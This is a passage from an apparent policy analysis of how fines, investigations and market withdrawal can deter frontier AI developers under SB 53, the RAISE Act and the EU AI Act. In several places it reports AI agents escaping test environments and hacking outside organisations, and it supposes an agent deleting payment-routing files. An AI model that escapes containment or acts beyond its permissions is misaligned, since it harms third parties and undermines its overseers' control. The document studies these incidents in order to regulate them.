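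Breaches of a safety framework are even harder to count. If the framework promises a daily check on who can access the model's weights, and the developer skips the check for 100 days, an attorney general could argue for 100 violations. The developer would reply that it committed only one, because it made a single decision to stop checking.

The number of violations can affect the total fine far more than the amount charged for each one. In 2020 a California trial court found that Johnson & Johnson had marketed pelvic-mesh implants deceptively. The court imposed $1,250 per violation, half the maximum under the state's consumer-protection laws, but it counted about 275,000 violations, mostly individual pieces of marketing material, for a total of $344 million. An appeal court later reduced the total to $302 million. Violations are less likely to multiply this way under SB 53, because a developer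 publishes one framework and files one report for each incident. Even a broad way of counting would usually find fewer than 100.

### Cooperation, past conduct and personal responsibility

California, New York and Illinois all base the penalty on the severity of the violation. New York and Illinois also set a higher maximum for repeat violations, while California applies the same $1 million cap to first and later offences (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A lower maximum for a first offence makes sense when that offence is probably an honest mistake under a new law, but it is harder to justify for AI if one deliberate breach, on the right model, can bring a developer most of the profit from non-compliance.

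The European Union's guidelines for competition fines give past conduct much more weight, allowing an increase of up to 100 per cent for each earlier infringement. Article 101 has no such scale, but it requires the Commission to take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice. A provider that signed the code and kept to most of it can therefore hope for a smaller fine.

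Discounts weaken deterrence unless the starting amount is raised to offset them. If every developer that admits a breach after being caught gets 30 per cent off, a fine of $200 million becomes $140 million, and its expected cost falls to $35 million. The starting amount would have to be about $286 million to restore the original deterrent effect.

The general penalty clauses in the state laws impose no fines on individual officers. The company pays and its shareholders bear the cost, while the manager who skipped the safeguard may have collected a bonus and left. RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS. American law has required something similar for company accounts since 2002, and an officer who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison. The risk of personal punishment gives an officer a reason to ask subordinates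 for evidence before signing, but also to insist on cautious wording that gives the regulator little information. The company can also undo much of a personal fine by reimbursing the officer.

### A small fine that made things worse

The best-known warning against small fines comes from a study of Israeli day-care centres, *A Fine Is a Price*. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten centres in Haifa for 20 weeks and counted the parents who collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, while the other four changed nothing.

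Late collections at the six centres rose over the following weeks to roughly twice their earlier level, while the control centres showed no such rise. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents went on arriving as late as before. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had at first relied on a teacher's goodwill, and might have worried about exhausting her patience, but came to see the fine as the price of a service. That price was low, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

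Becker's formula cannot explain this, because even a tiny fine should reduce lateness a little. But ten day-care centres are a small sample, and parents differ from companies. A frontier developer has lawyers who calculate its exposure, and embarrassment probably affects the company less than it affects a parent facing a tired teacher, though employees may feel it more. If safety staff have persuaded managers to delay a release because skipping a test would be wrong, a known fine of $1 million lets the managers reply that the company can simply pay. The result after the fine ended should also worry a legislature that plans to start low and raise the sum later, since the earlier sense of obligation may not return.

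### Data-protection and competition fines

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for the AI Act's percentage fines. Since May 2018 it has allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked how many outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, received visitors' data from each of more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the law became enforceable, the number fell by 15 per cent for visitors from the EU, but by the end of 2018 it had returned to its earlier level.

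The first very large fine came only in January 2019, when France's regulator fined Google €50 million. Websites may have reacted to the maximum fine at first and then learned how rarely anyone paid one. The study cannot separate the effect of the fear of fines from that of the legal advice and publicity that arrived in the same weeks. Most of the websites were also small compared with a frontier developer, and a regulator could hardly monitor them all.

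Actual fines tend to fall well below the ceiling. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR fine up to that time, for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. Meta's turnover the year before was about $117 billion, so the ceiling was about $4.7 billion and the fine was a little over a quarter of that. If the Commission used the same fraction of its AI Act ceiling, the company with $20 billion in turnover would pay about $170 million, less than the $200 million needed to protect the safeguard.

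Studies of cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices, have estimated both sides of Becker's comparison. *Cartels* (Combe, Monnier and Legal, 2008) estimated the chance that the European Commission would catch a cartel in any given year at about 13 per cent. The study could include only cartels that the Commission had eventually caught, so the figure for all cartels is probably lower. *Cartel Overcharges and the Deterrent Effect of EU Competition Law* (Smuda, 2014) collected 191 estimates of how much European cartels had raised prices. The overcharge averaged about 21 per cent of the selling price, and Smuda concluded that the fines were too low to deter cartels.

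As a rough example, a cartel with sales of $1 billion a year that lasts six years and overcharges by 20 per cent gains up to $1.2 billion. Under the Commission's guidelines, the basic fine is a percentage of one year's sales multiplied by the number of years, plus a further percentage of one year's sales. At 17 per cent for each, which is within the Commission's usual range, the fine is $1.19 billion. The chance of being caught at some point in six years is about 57 per cent, so the expected fine is about $670 million, little more than half the gain.

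Regulators have far fewer companies to watch in frontier AI than in cartel enforcement, but violations can be harder to detect. A cartel leaves evidence in prices and in the records of several companies, whereas a decision to shorten a safety test may be known to only a few people at one developer. The developer's gain is also harder to estimate than a cartel's, because no market price shows how much it saved.

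### Passing the fine on, and paying to win a race

A developer can't easily pass a fine for past conduct on to its customers, because the fine does not change what it costs to serve the next customer. Critics often object that companies do pass fines on, but if raising prices would increase the developer's profit, it would already have raised them. Where every developer expects to pay some fines, prices may rise, but developers still have an incentive to comply. Suppose the safeguard costs $50 million, the expected fine for not having it is $60 million, and the developer can recover 60 per cent of either cost from customers. Compliance is still cheaper, because the developer bears $20 million if it complies and $24 million if it does not.

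The race between developers is a more serious problem for the formula. Suppose that a new model will earn $3 billion a year in extra profit while it leads the market, and that skipping an evaluation lets the developer release it two months earlier. The developer gains $500 million, so if it has a one-in-four chance of paying the fine, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. That is 10 per cent of the company's turnover and more than three times the European ceiling. With a fine at that ceiling, the developer would comply only if it thought its chance of paying in full was at least 83 per cent.

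A rule that binds all the leading companies removes one motive for cutting corners, the fear that a rival is about to do so, but the temptation to gain a lead remains. Where a two-month lead is worth that much, an authority may deter this more effectively with the power to delay or restrict the model, which takes away the gain. StateScoop reports that RAISE Act 2.0 could also limit the computing resources that AI companies use, and a developer might fear such a limit more than a fine of $3 million a day.

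### Fines that reward silence

A developer that reports an incident may reveal that it broke its own framework, and in California it might then owe $1 million. If it says nothing and the state has a one-in-four chance of finding out, it risks $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for the missing report. Its expected cost is then $500,000, half the cost of reporting. Multiplying both fines by 100 would keep that ratio the same but raise the cost of reporting to $100 million.

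Whether fines deter a developer from hiding an incident depends on the ratio between the penalty for hiding it and the penalty for the breach it would reveal. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the first must be more than three times the second. New York's second-tier fine is exactly three times its first-tier fine, so a developer facing those odds would be indifferent between hiding and disclosing the incident, provided a court treated the concealment as a subsequent violation.

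Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, propose fining violators who report themselves roughly what they could expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the full fine for the skipped safeguard is $220 million and the chance of detection is 25%, the expected fine for staying silent is $55 million. A developer that could report itself and pay $52 million would do so, and would still lose more than the $50 million it saved by skipping the safeguard.

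Competition authorities go further and waive the entire fine for the first cartel member to confess. This works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that broke a rule alone has no accomplices who could report it, though the fear of a whistleblower among its staff might create similar pressure.

Large fines can also make developers promise less. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 does not set specific standards for the framework, so each developer chooses its own commitments. A promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a commitment to run a specific test before every release. A $1 million fine probably has little effect on what developers promise, but a fine of 3 per cent of turnover would lead their lawyers to check every sentence. A legislature that wants larger fines therefore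 also needs to set some minimum content for frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* partly addresses this problem by making developers pay outside auditors to check their compliance and by penalising missed audits.

### Publicity instead of money

Some supporters of the state laws see the fines as secondary. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. On this view, a developer caught breaking a public promise loses customers, staff and investors, which hurts it more than a $1 million fine.

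Share prices give this some support. Ford and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms*, studied a small set of announcements of fines and found that the companies' shares fell by about 1 per cent within three days, which would be $2 billion for a company worth $200 billion. In almost every case the loss in market value was far larger than the fine. But the fall may reflect more than a damaged reputation, because investors may also expect further fines, or lower profits once the company has to obey the law.

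Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied penalties that British financial regulators announced only once a case was complete. They found reputational losses nearly nine times the size of the fines when the misconduct had hurt the company's own customers or investors, but no such losses when it had hurt third parties. Customers have more reason to punish a company that might cheat them next than one that harmed strangers.

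This is a serious limit for frontier AI, because the losses that most concern legislators fall on third parties, such as a hospital that suffers a cyberattack but never bought the model. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied harm of that kind, water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year, mostly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Non-monetary sanctions, such as formal warnings, had no detectable effect. The mills were regularly monitored and reported their own discharges, so after one fine they had good reason to expect that further violations would be fined. New York and Illinois will not have comparable records from AI developers until their laws have been in force for some time.

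## Investigating a developer and imposing a penalty

Before a developer pays a fine, an authority has to gather evidence, hear the developer's defence and be ready to justify its decision in court. In the European Union, most of this work falls to the Commission and its AI Office. An employee or a customer might give the office its first hint that a provider released a model with systemic risk without the outside evaluation it should have had. Mätzler reports that the office has opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model have a statutory right to complain about its provider. A complaint does not establish a breach, but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* points out that a well-supported one can give the office the facts it needs to open an inquiry.

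### Gathering the evidence

According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool and may use its formal powers if those talks leave its concerns unresolved. In the example, it might ask which outside experts tested the model and receive only a vague answer.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission could then send the provider an information request. Failing to comply or giving a false reply is itself an infringement. If the provider claimed that an outside laboratory had tested the released model, when it had tested only an earlier version, the Commission's text of Article 101 would allow a fine for the misleading answer without first requiring proof that the missing test broke the Act. The article does not specify whether the maximum fine applies to each infringement or to all infringements together.

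If the documents do not settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* says the office can do this either to check compliance when the provider's information has proved insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The office can therefore test a dangerous model even if it does not suspect the provider of breaking a rule.

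The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, sets out how much access the provider must give. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and every level of access the provider gives its own staff. Employees may be able to switch off safeguards that usually stay on for paying customers, to test what the model can do without them. The Commission can also make the provider disable any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could read the test questions and train the model to pass them.

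The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. It must also check that they can keep the model secure. These precautions are sensible, but they may shrink an already small pool of experts, since people who know how to test frontier models have often learned by working for the companies that build them.

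### Measures and commitments

Once the Commission has found a problem, it can request measures under Article 93. In the example, it might ask the provider to arrange the missing evaluation and limit access to the model until the results are available. The provider may instead offer commitments, such as outside tests of its next three models, and the Commission can make those commitments binding.

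Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which a company can settle an investigation without a formal finding that it broke the rules. A settlement appeals to a developer because people suing it could otherwise cite the finding, and it saves the Commission years of litigation. But Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the office is reluctant to confront them.

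The Commission can reopen a settled case if the provider breaks its commitments, if the decision to close the case was based on incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

### From formal proceedings to payment

The Commission can use all these powers without opening formal proceedings, but it must open proceedings if it is considering a fine. The table shows the stages of a case from that opening, under Article 101 and the implementing regulation.

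| Stage | What the Commission does | What the provider can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Starts proceedings that may end in a fine | Prepare its defence | None |
| Preliminary findings | Tells the provider what it believes the provider did wrong | See the file and reply in up to 50 pages, plus annexes | At least 21 days for the reply |
| Decision | Imposes a fine or closes the case | Ask the Court of Justice to review a fine | Five years from the end of the conduct, with extensions |
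| Court review | Defends the decision | Argue that the fine is unlawful or too high | The Commission's five-year clock stops |
| Collection | Enforces payment, with help from member states | Ask for time to pay | Five years after the decision becomes final |

The provider receives the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with other people's business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the full file, but they may not share it with the provider's staff. This lets a competitor supply evidence without revealing its secrets to a rival, but the provider's own engineers may be best able to spot a mistake in that evidence.

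The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks a larger one.

The Commission ordinarily has five years after a breach ends to impose a fine. If the breach ended on 1 March 2027, when the provider arranged the evaluation, the Commission would have until 1 March 2032. An information request, a request for access to the model or an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years, so a request sent on 1 February 2031 would extend the deadline to 1 February 2036. The period can restart more than once, but the final deadline is ten years after the breach ended, or 1 March 2037, plus any time the case spends in court.

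A long deadline helps an office with few staff, but it also allows the kind of delay that weakens a fine's deterrent effect.

### Where the Commission can choose

Under Article 101, the Commission "may" impose a fine, so it can decline to do so even when it has proved a breach. To impose one, it must show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Intent is easiest to prove from internal messages, such as one in which a manager tells staff to skip an evaluation because it would delay the release.

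Negligence will probably matter more than intent in cases about autonomous agents, because no developer tells its agents to break into another company. The Commission would have to argue that a careful developer would have contained or monitored them better. Virkkunen's remark that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing could help either side, since such a developer is unlikely to have intended the harm but may have been careless to run the agents. An earlier escape by the same developer's agents would strengthen the case for negligence, because it would make the next one easier to foresee.

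Only some providers can claim the credit that Article 101 gives for commitments in the code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Christoph adds that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other providers to expect more information requests.

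Signing also carries a risk, because a provider that promised outside evaluations and then skipped one can hardly claim that it did not know what reasonable care required. Meta could still argue that it met the Act's duties in another way, but it would have to explain how in more detail.

### Taking a model off the market

An order to restrict or withdraw a model can cost a developer more than any fine. Suppose the company with $20 billion in turnover makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, or about $11 million a day. After 55 days off the market there, it would have lost as much in sales as the maximum fine of $600 million, although it would have saved the cost of serving those customers. Some of them would have moved to a rival and might not come back.

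In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so only if there is a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks sound at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A provider might challenge such an order by arguing that the regulation itself exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission adopted it under provisions that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A power to ban a model temporarily goes much further than arrangements such as a reply deadline or a page limit. Article 101 also does not list disobeying an interim measure as a ground for a fine, though the Commission could still fine the provider for the underlying infringement.

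The Commission ultimately relies on fines to enforce even an ordinary request under Article 93. If the company with $4 billion in annual EU sales refused to withdraw its model, the Commission could fine it up to $600 million. A determined developer might prefer to pay the fine and keep selling, unless the Commission could fine it repeatedly. But probably few of its business customers would want to rely on a model that the authorities had declared unsafe.

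Authorities have several reasons to be slow with this power:

- European companies that built products on the model would lose them suddenly, without having done anything wrong.
- The Commission would have to act while the evidence was still uncertain. A court can return a fine that the Commission should not have imposed, but it cannot return two months of lost business so easily.
- A recall order would do little about an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
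- Withdrawal from the European market may not remove the danger. A developer could still run the model inside its own laboratory in California, and an agent that escaped from there could attack a European server.

The last point matters most for the incidents of 2026, which began in test environments rather than in products on sale. Better containment would reduce this kind of danger more than a sales ban would, and the Commission can ask for it as a mitigation measure if an evaluation gives it sufficient grounds. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, and said it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control.

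### The record since August 2026

Before its enforcement powers took effect, the EU relied on developers' goodwill for access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that talks with OpenAI were under way and that cooperation with Anthropic was more difficult. But officials quoted by Euronext said both companies told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they became public.

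The Commission could use its formal powers from 2 August, and it sent its first requests for information about three weeks later. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. One set, sent to developers of advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and summaries of training data. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) adds that some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

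The Commission did not name the recipients. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes a spokesman as saying that these were "simple" requests and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing. The word "simple" could mislead a provider. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it sends a false reply. For general-purpose models, however, a provider can also be fined under Article 101 for failing to comply with an Article 91 request.

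In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays Euronews' finding that both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. This was not a formal investigation, as Virkkunen was still describing formal investigations as a possibility a month later, according to ECO.

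The companies may have a defence in the Act's exemption for research. Constantin reports that lawyers think it puts testing outside the Commission's powers. On that view, the Act might not cover an agent that escapes from a test, even if the agent damages a European company. The Commission can reply that a provider's duties begin before release, because its guidelines state that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. But the guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. The exemption should be a weaker defence if the developer released the model before the test.

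On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that the Commission asked which models had caused the incidents and how the companies had changed their practices. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

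By early December the Commission had announced no formal proceedings and no fine against a model provider under the AI Act. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, when it wrote to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December about apps that create fake nude images (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026).

Campaigners want the Commission to move faster. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. An open letter that Uuk summarises calls on the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. But four months of questions is not unusually slow. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's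 duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The stronger criticism is that the Commission has not announced an evaluation of any model, although it has doubts about what the developers themselves know.

### Staff and expertise

According to Soares, the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. If the safety team divided its time equally among the 12 developers that Epoch AI identified as the makers of the largest models, about three people would work on each. A developer under investigation can assign far more than three lawyers to its case.

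Most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to a statement by Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has also recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of them academics, and called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss models that had escaped control. Panel members can help with evaluations, but they are not a permanent investigating team.

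The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Until then, the office will have to choose its cases. Touzet would have it concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks.

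The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment. Without them, its evaluators would have to test a dangerous model on the provider's computers, in the kind of environment that agents have already escaped.

### Developers outside Europe

The AI Act covers providers that place models on the European market, wherever they are based. Most of the companies the Commission is likely to investigate are American, and so are many of the witnesses and records it would need. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses to supply documents or access, but it has no police power in California. Its inspectors can visit premises and interview people in cases about certain AI systems, but its main powers over general-purpose models are to request documents and access to the model.

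A company with large European sales will usually cooperate, because it has revenue to lose. One that sells little in Europe can leave, and if it has no assets there, the Commission may be unable to collect a fine. An American government that dislikes European regulation could also retaliate against the EU for bringing a case. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July, under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened severe consequences, according to Soares.

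The US government may also influence who gets access to the models. White reports in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July about American control over access to frontier models. If the US government restricted who could use a model, its developer might face a European demand for staff-level access that it was banned from granting under the American restrictions.

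### California and New York

To penalize a developer under SB 53, California's attorney general has to sue, and a court decides whether the developer owes anything, whereas the European Commission investigates and sets the fine itself before any court becomes involved. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties. If the office is busy with other cases, neither the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, nor a member of the public can seek them instead. SB 53 also has no equivalent of Article 92 of the EU AI Act, so it gives the attorney general no special right to test a model.

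New York has added a specialist regulator. The law's sponsors describe it in the New York State Senate's December 2025 announcement as an office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The office can write rules, charge developers fees to cover its costs and publish an annual report on AI safety. The attorney general can still sue for the main penalties.

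Fees give the New York office an income that does not depend on the state's annual budget negotiations. The office can also write rules that clarify a vague duty before anyone breaches it, whereas in California that clarity would have to come from court decisions. The New York office may still take time to become useful, because a bank regulator's staff know how to supervise large companies but not how to test an AI model.

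Both states rely heavily on the developer's own published framework, so an enforcer has to compare what the developer promised with what it did. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made this comparison for OpenAI and alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year.

OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under the framework, OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI will then give the model a tier from one to three for each risk, which determines the safeguards. But the published reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no such tiers.

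OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and had placed Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project objects that this framework does not cover loss of control, the danger that the agents' escape had just made prominent. OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices meet particular legal requirements.

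The public documents are not enough to prove or disprove this allegation. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them, and the attorney general would need internal records to check. If it did, the dispute would depend on whether its framework had promised publication. OpenAI might also argue that its older assessments served the same purpose, and a court would have to interpret the framework to decide whether they did.

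If a court found against OpenAI and counted one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If it counted the four missing tiers separately for each release, the maximum would be $12 million. The Midas Project could make its case from published documents only because OpenAI had named specific risks and tiers, so developers have another reason to keep their promises vague. The sponsors of New York's law say it requires a developer to publish a justification for any change to its framework within 30 days, so outsiders could at least see that the developer had lowered its standards.

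## Penalising economic harm after it has occurred

Existing AI laws fine developers for breaking rules. A legislature could instead let an authority fine a company because its AI system caused significant economic harm, even if the company broke no specific rule. The authority would then not have to predict how an autonomous agent might go wrong.

Developers can't always predict economic harm either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Meta, raised this objection to the first version of New York's RAISE Act. The objection is stronger against a fine for harm, because a developer could comply with the RAISE Act by following its procedures. The legislature could limit the fine to harm that a careful developer would have foreseen, but then the authority would again have to judge how careful the developer was.

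### A fine or a tax

A tax on harm makes a company pay for the losses it causes, however careful it was. If a developer's AI agents cause $30 million of losses in a year, it owes $30 million, and it can work out which safeguards would cost less than the tax they would save. A fine is a punishment, so the authority usually has to show some fault. The fine can also exceed the harm, to make up for cases that go undetected.

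The tax also gives a developer a reason to limit how much it does. A developer that runs twice as many agents with the same care can expect to pay about twice the tax. If it paid only when careless, it would have no such reason to run fewer agents. But a tax works best for frequent, measurable harm, such as pollution from a factory. For a disaster that may never happen, the tax amounts to strict liability with the money going to the state.

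American law on oil spills combines features of both. The Clean Water Act sets a maximum penalty per barrel. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, this was $1,100, or $4,300 for gross negligence. The government can impose the lower rate without proving carelessness. A court found that BP had been grossly negligent and that 3.19 million barrels had entered the Gulf of Mexico, so the maximum penalty was about $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion. An AI statute could similarly set a penalty for each hour of an outage or each compromised account, which an authority can measure more easily than lost profits.

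### Which losses count

Almost any successful product costs somebody money, so the statute has to say which losses count. The table gives one reasonable set of choices.

| Loss | Count it? | Reason or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged equipment and destroyed data | Yes | Backups may make the loss much smaller than it first appears |
| Stolen money | Yes | The thief gains what the victim loses, but the victim still needs protection |
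| Profits lost in an outage | Yes | The authority must subtract sales that businesses make later |
| Investigation and repair | Yes | Some of the work may be an upgrade that the victim needed anyway |
| Falls in share prices | No | Investors may be reacting to the expected fine |
| Sales lost to a better or cheaper AI product | No | Customers gain from the competition |
| Wages lost to automation | No | The system is doing what its buyer lawfully wanted |

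If a translation agency loses $10 million of business to an AI service, the agency's former customers get cheaper translations. Fines for such losses would fall most heavily on the developers of the most useful systems. Workers who lose their jobs to automation may need help, but a government can provide it through taxes and benefits without treating the developer as a wrongdoer. Losses from unlawful competition should count towards a fine, such as the profits a rival loses when an agent sabotages the rival's website to win customers.

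It is easy to exaggerate the losses from an outage. Suppose a shop normally sells $100,000 of goods in two days and cannot take payments during that time. If customers make $70,000 of those purchases the following week, the shop has lost $30,000 of sales. At a profit margin of 40 per cent, it is $12,000 worse off, plus any spoiled stock and extra wages. Another shop that accepts cash may have gained from the outage.

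### How large a loss must be

SB 53 and the first RAISE Act both use a figure of $1 billion, but neither fines a developer for causing a loss of that size. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks, which it defines partly as risks of more than $1 billion in property damage or loss from a single incident. According to IAPP, the first RAISE Act defined critical harm as at least $1 billion in damages, or death or serious injury to 100 or more people. That definition covered the dangers developers had to guard against, and the penalties were for violating the act.

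A developer could therefore comply with SB 53, cause a $5 billion loss and owe no penalty under the Act, while one that broke its own framework could owe up to $1 million even if it harmed nobody.

SB 53's definition refers to "damage to, or loss of, property", while the first RAISE Act's definition referred to damage to "rights in money or property". A court might decide that an outage that only stopped shops from making sales met the RAISE Act's definition but not SB 53's.

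If a legislature set $1 billion as the trigger for a fine equal to the whole loss, a company would owe nothing for a loss of $990 million but $1.01 billion for a loss of $1.01 billion. The company would then have a strong reason to dispute the last $20 million of the loss. Charging only for the amount above $1 billion would reduce the fine for the larger loss to $10 million, but would leave the first $1 billion unpunished. A lower trigger, perhaps $50 million, would reduce both problems, though the authority would have more cases to investigate.

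The statute should also combine losses with a common cause. An agent that steals $400 from each of three million people has taken $1.2 billion, although no single victim has suffered a large loss.

### Whose system caused the harm

An agent may use one company's model, another company's software and permissions a customer chose. The authority needs records of what each component did, and the customer may hold most of them. If the agent used an open-weight model on a private computer, there may be no useful records.

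The authority must also consider what would have happened without the AI system. If a gang would have stolen $80 million by its usual methods and stole $100 million with a model's help, the model contributed $20 million of the loss, but the authority can only estimate the first figure. SB 53 avoids some of this difficulty because its test is whether a model would "materially contribute" to the harm, but an authority imposing a fine must also decide the amount.

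The first RAISE Act set a stricter test for harm inflicted by another person. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the other person's conduct had to be a foreseeable result of those activities that the developer could reasonably have prevented. Applying this test to a fine for harm would protect a developer whose model played a small part in an elaborate crime. It would also encourage every developer to argue that its customers behaved unpredictably.

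### Losses that victims often cannot recover

In many legal systems, a person who carelessly causes purely financial loss usually owes no compensation. A loss is purely financial if it does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. An English court applied this rule in *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), after workmen damaged a cable and cut off a factory's electricity. The factory's owner recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in the furnace and the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the profit on other batches that it was unable to melt during the power cut.

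California's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2019, when it barred negligence claims by businesses that had lost customers because a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents out of the area. German law also restricts such claims by default, but French law has no general rule against them.

Courts mainly fear that one careless act could create claims without any clear limit. For example, a shop loses sales, its supplier loses orders and the supplier's driver loses overtime. Adding up these losses can also overstate the cost to society, since some of the lost sales go to other shops.

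A payments outage can therefore cause large losses but few successful claims. A shop that cannot take cards has suffered no property damage. It may be able to sue its payments company under their contract, which probably limits the amount, but it is unlikely to have a contract with the model's developer. A public fine could take these losses into account, because the authority does not need a victim with a right to sue. It could also count thousands of losses too small to justify a lawsuit. The victims would receive none of the fine unless the statute gave them a share.

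A fine based on economic harm would again risk unlimited liability, so the legislature would need to decide how far along the chain of losses to count. It could also change the rule on private claims, as Congress did after a large oil spill in Alaska. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 lets businesses claim lost profits even if the oil damaged someone else's property.

### A two-day payments outage

Suppose a payments company (the operator) uses an AI agent to maintain its computers. It bought the agent from a second company (the deployer), which built it on a model from a third (the developer). The developer skipped a test that would have shown the model sometimes deletes files it wrongly classifies as unused. The deployer let customers switch off human approval for deletions. The operator switched it off and gave the agent access to every system.

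The agent deletes the files that direct card payments to the right bank. Payments stop for two days, and businesses and households lose $2 billion after allowing for purchases made later. The developer had saved $20 million by skipping the test, the deployer $5 million by leaving out a permanent approval step, and the operator $2 million in wages. An investigator assigns 30 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 20 per cent to the deployer and 50 per cent to the operator.

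The table shows what each would pay under three rules. The profit-based rule charges three times the gain, the same multiple New York allows for corporate crimes.

| Rule | Developer | Deployer | Operator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full harm from each careless company | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion | $6 billion |
| Share of harm | $600 million | $400 million | $1 billion | $2 billion |
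| Three times the profit | $60 million | $15 million | $6 million | $81 million |

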